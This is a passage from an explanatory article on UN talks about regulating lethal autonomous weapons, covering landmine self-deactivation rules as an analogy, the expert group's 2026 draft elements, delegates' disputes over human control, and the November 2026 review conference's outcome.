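- Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

If an army scatters 1,000 mines, up to 100 may still be dangerous after a month, but only one after four months. The rules for anti-vehicle mines are much looser. These mines need a mechanism that disables them only to the extent feasible, and it has to work only once the mine no longer serves its military purpose, so an army could argue that a minefield on a hostile border serves its purpose for decades.

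The protocol also lets soldiers lay anti-personnel mines by hand without a timer if they mark, fence and guard the minefield. A fence keeps civilians out, so the decision to lay the mines stays valid for longer. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report with the Red Cross, similarly proposes controls on a weapon's surroundings as well as its settings, such as the types of target it can attack.

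The 30-day limit for mines would be far too long for a drone that searches a road, because a drone moves around and a mine does not. The rule's structure is more useful than its figures. It combines a deadline with a maximum failure rate and a backup. Without that maximum, a deadline might achieve little. If the shutdown timer failed in one drone in ten, three drones in a swarm of 30 would keep searching past the deadline.

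### The elements that the expert group adopted

On 4 September 2026, the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopted a set of "elements" for a possible international instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to them. The elements are not a treaty, and the group's mandate was to write them without deciding whether they would become one.

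The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) developed the proposed limits from its rolling text. The table shows what its December 2025 draft contained for each stage of a weapon's life.

| Stage | What states should do under the draft | Effect on human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Build in a way to deactivate the weapon in time, a self-destruct mechanism, or both. Reduce bias in the data | Engineers have to prepare for a later decision to stop |
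| Testing and review | Run realistic simulations, review the weapon's legality, and review it again after changes that significantly affect targeting | Testers and lawyers check early decisions before anyone relies on them |
| Planning | Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | The commander has to decide again when a limit runs out |
| Use | Keep a responsible chain of command, have a person assess the legal obligations, and stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission | The machine cannot replace the commander's plan with another |
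| Afterwards | Investigate incidents that may have broken the law | Investigators can trace a strike back to earlier choices |

The draft also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires in the circumstances. The same drone might therefore be lawful to use in some places but not others.

None of these limits has a number. According to an unofficial transcript of the final session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Red Cross noted that the draft sets no maximum area or time, and gave this as a reason for states not to weaken the wording any further. An inspector can count how many mines are still live after 30 days, but with no maximum time, a commander who sends a drone out for five days has still set a limit on duration.

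### What changed in the final week

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised text on 3 September. He had removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The paragraph would have applied when a government orders or sells a weapon, possibly years before anyone plans a strike with it.

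In den Bosch also softened the rule on testing and training. The December draft required states to ensure that people understand a weapon's abilities, weaknesses and likely effects. Because understanding is hard to guarantee, the revised text required only that it be possible. A commander who had not read the test report might meet the new requirement, as long as the report was available and clear.

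The chair had dropped the number of engagements from his suggestions because the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but Norway, Nigeria, the Red Cross and others wanted it back. Norway's delegate explained that a weapon could carry out a certain number of strikes and then need a new authorisation, which would keep the results in line with what the commander intended. A drone limited to two strikes, for example, would have to return or request authorisation before a third, even with hours of battery left. The following week, In den Bosch's summary of the adopted elements mentioned "relevant measures" of control but did not list them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another unofficial transcript.

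States also had different interpretations of the ban on machines that change their own missions. Israel objected to requiring a person's approval for each change, because software might lawfully update itself within limits people had set. Just before the adoption, Turkey said on the record at a United Nations meeting that the paragraph allows autonomous functions within mission parameters a person has already authorised. On that reading, a planner who authorises a swarm to attack "any military vehicle in the district" has approved in advance every switch from one vehicle to another.

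In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the final report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

### Can people exercise control before launch?

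According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked in 2025 whether people could in some situations exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

By September 2026 his draft said that people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's expected effects that it will comply with the law. Israel found this too strict because it could require a human determination for each use. Its delegate said people can exercise judgement through design, settings, mission planning and activation. Norway found the clause too lax because a state could read it to mean that one determination before activation is always enough. Its delegate argued that the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

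Norway and Ireland wanted the text to say that people must remain able to act on their judgements while the system operates. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. Norway replied that its wording meant people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the point when the law requires one, not that they must control it constantly.

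This reply works fairly well for Singapore's example, because the captain's earlier decision still holds a few seconds later. Norway's wording would be much harder to satisfy with a drone that has no communications link. A state that accepted that wording would have to keep such missions short or fly them only where little changes.

According to Pakistan, the two sides differed because the American proposals imposed a duty to act with care, which a diligent commander could fulfil "whatever the system was capable of doing". Pakistan wanted people to have the capacity to act, which depends on the weapon as well as the commander. That would require engineers to provide a link or another way to stop the weapon, whereas a duty of care might only require the commander to think hard before launch.

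Delegates argued about word order. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to the older "human judgment and control" because the older phrase suggested continuous supervision. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it might include a machine controlling itself. Turkey's statement shows that the new order prevailed.

### Reasons for and against binding rules

The Red Cross wants a treaty and called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations in 2027, but asked for two additions (ICRC, 2026, a summary of its August working paper). One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The other would limit the rest to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, and exclude those that are military only because of their use, purpose or location. A house is a military target while soldiers fire from it, but the soldiers may leave and a family may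 return before the weapon arrives. The Red Cross told the group that this limit makes it much less likely that the object a weapon strikes has become civilian.

The same reasoning supports the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people. A fighter can surrender or collapse from a wound in a second, so an early decision to attack people goes out of date faster than one to attack tanks. The Red Cross delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

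American diplomats proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care" in March instead of "human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They argued that existing law does not require stricter wording, which could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. Like the Pentagon's directive, the phrase allows people to exercise that judgement before launch. It describes the commander's conduct and sets no limit on the weapon.

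Russia agrees that human control matters but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate saw no convincing argument for preventive bans or restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful. He also called it counterproductive to discuss these weapons outside the CCW, a forum in which Russia can block a decision.

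Austria takes the opposite view and wants to avoid a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law. Israel and Norway both accept the existing law but disagree about whether it lets people complete their judgments before launch, which supports Austria's concern. Panama added that human control helps establish who is responsible when a strike breaks the law.

The number of states that want to negotiate has grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records a statement by 42 states in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including a majority of the CCW's members. The size of this group matters less than usual, though, because the CCW decides by consensus. *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) finds that several great powers consistently oppose new rules while weaker states form coalitions to gain influence, and that the two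 together hinder the concessions that consensus normally encourages.

### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for a review conference, held every five years. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for one year of treaty negotiations (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws partly on Associated Press reporting.

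They did not succeed. After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to work on an instrument. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, The Guardian reported that Russia drew out the talks to resist tougher limits and that the United States did not support binding rules.

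Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, said they agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Anews reports that in English he spoke of "the elaboration of an international instrument". The difference may only be one of translation, but either word lets a government take part without conceding that the result should be a treaty.

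Thoni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, both called the mandate a significant achievement. Nakamitsu said a binding instrument was still possible, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The group had counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference, Anews reports.

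Supporters could also try the UN General Assembly, where no single government can block a decision. In October its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with the support of 163 states. The resolution does not oblige any state to negotiate, and not all 163 have said they want binding rules.

Many governments thought the 1996 landmine deadlines were too weak, so they negotiated outside the CCW, which requires consensus, and agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons, negotiated without the major military powers, could set firm limits on time, area and targets, but those limits might not bind the countries with the largest programmes.
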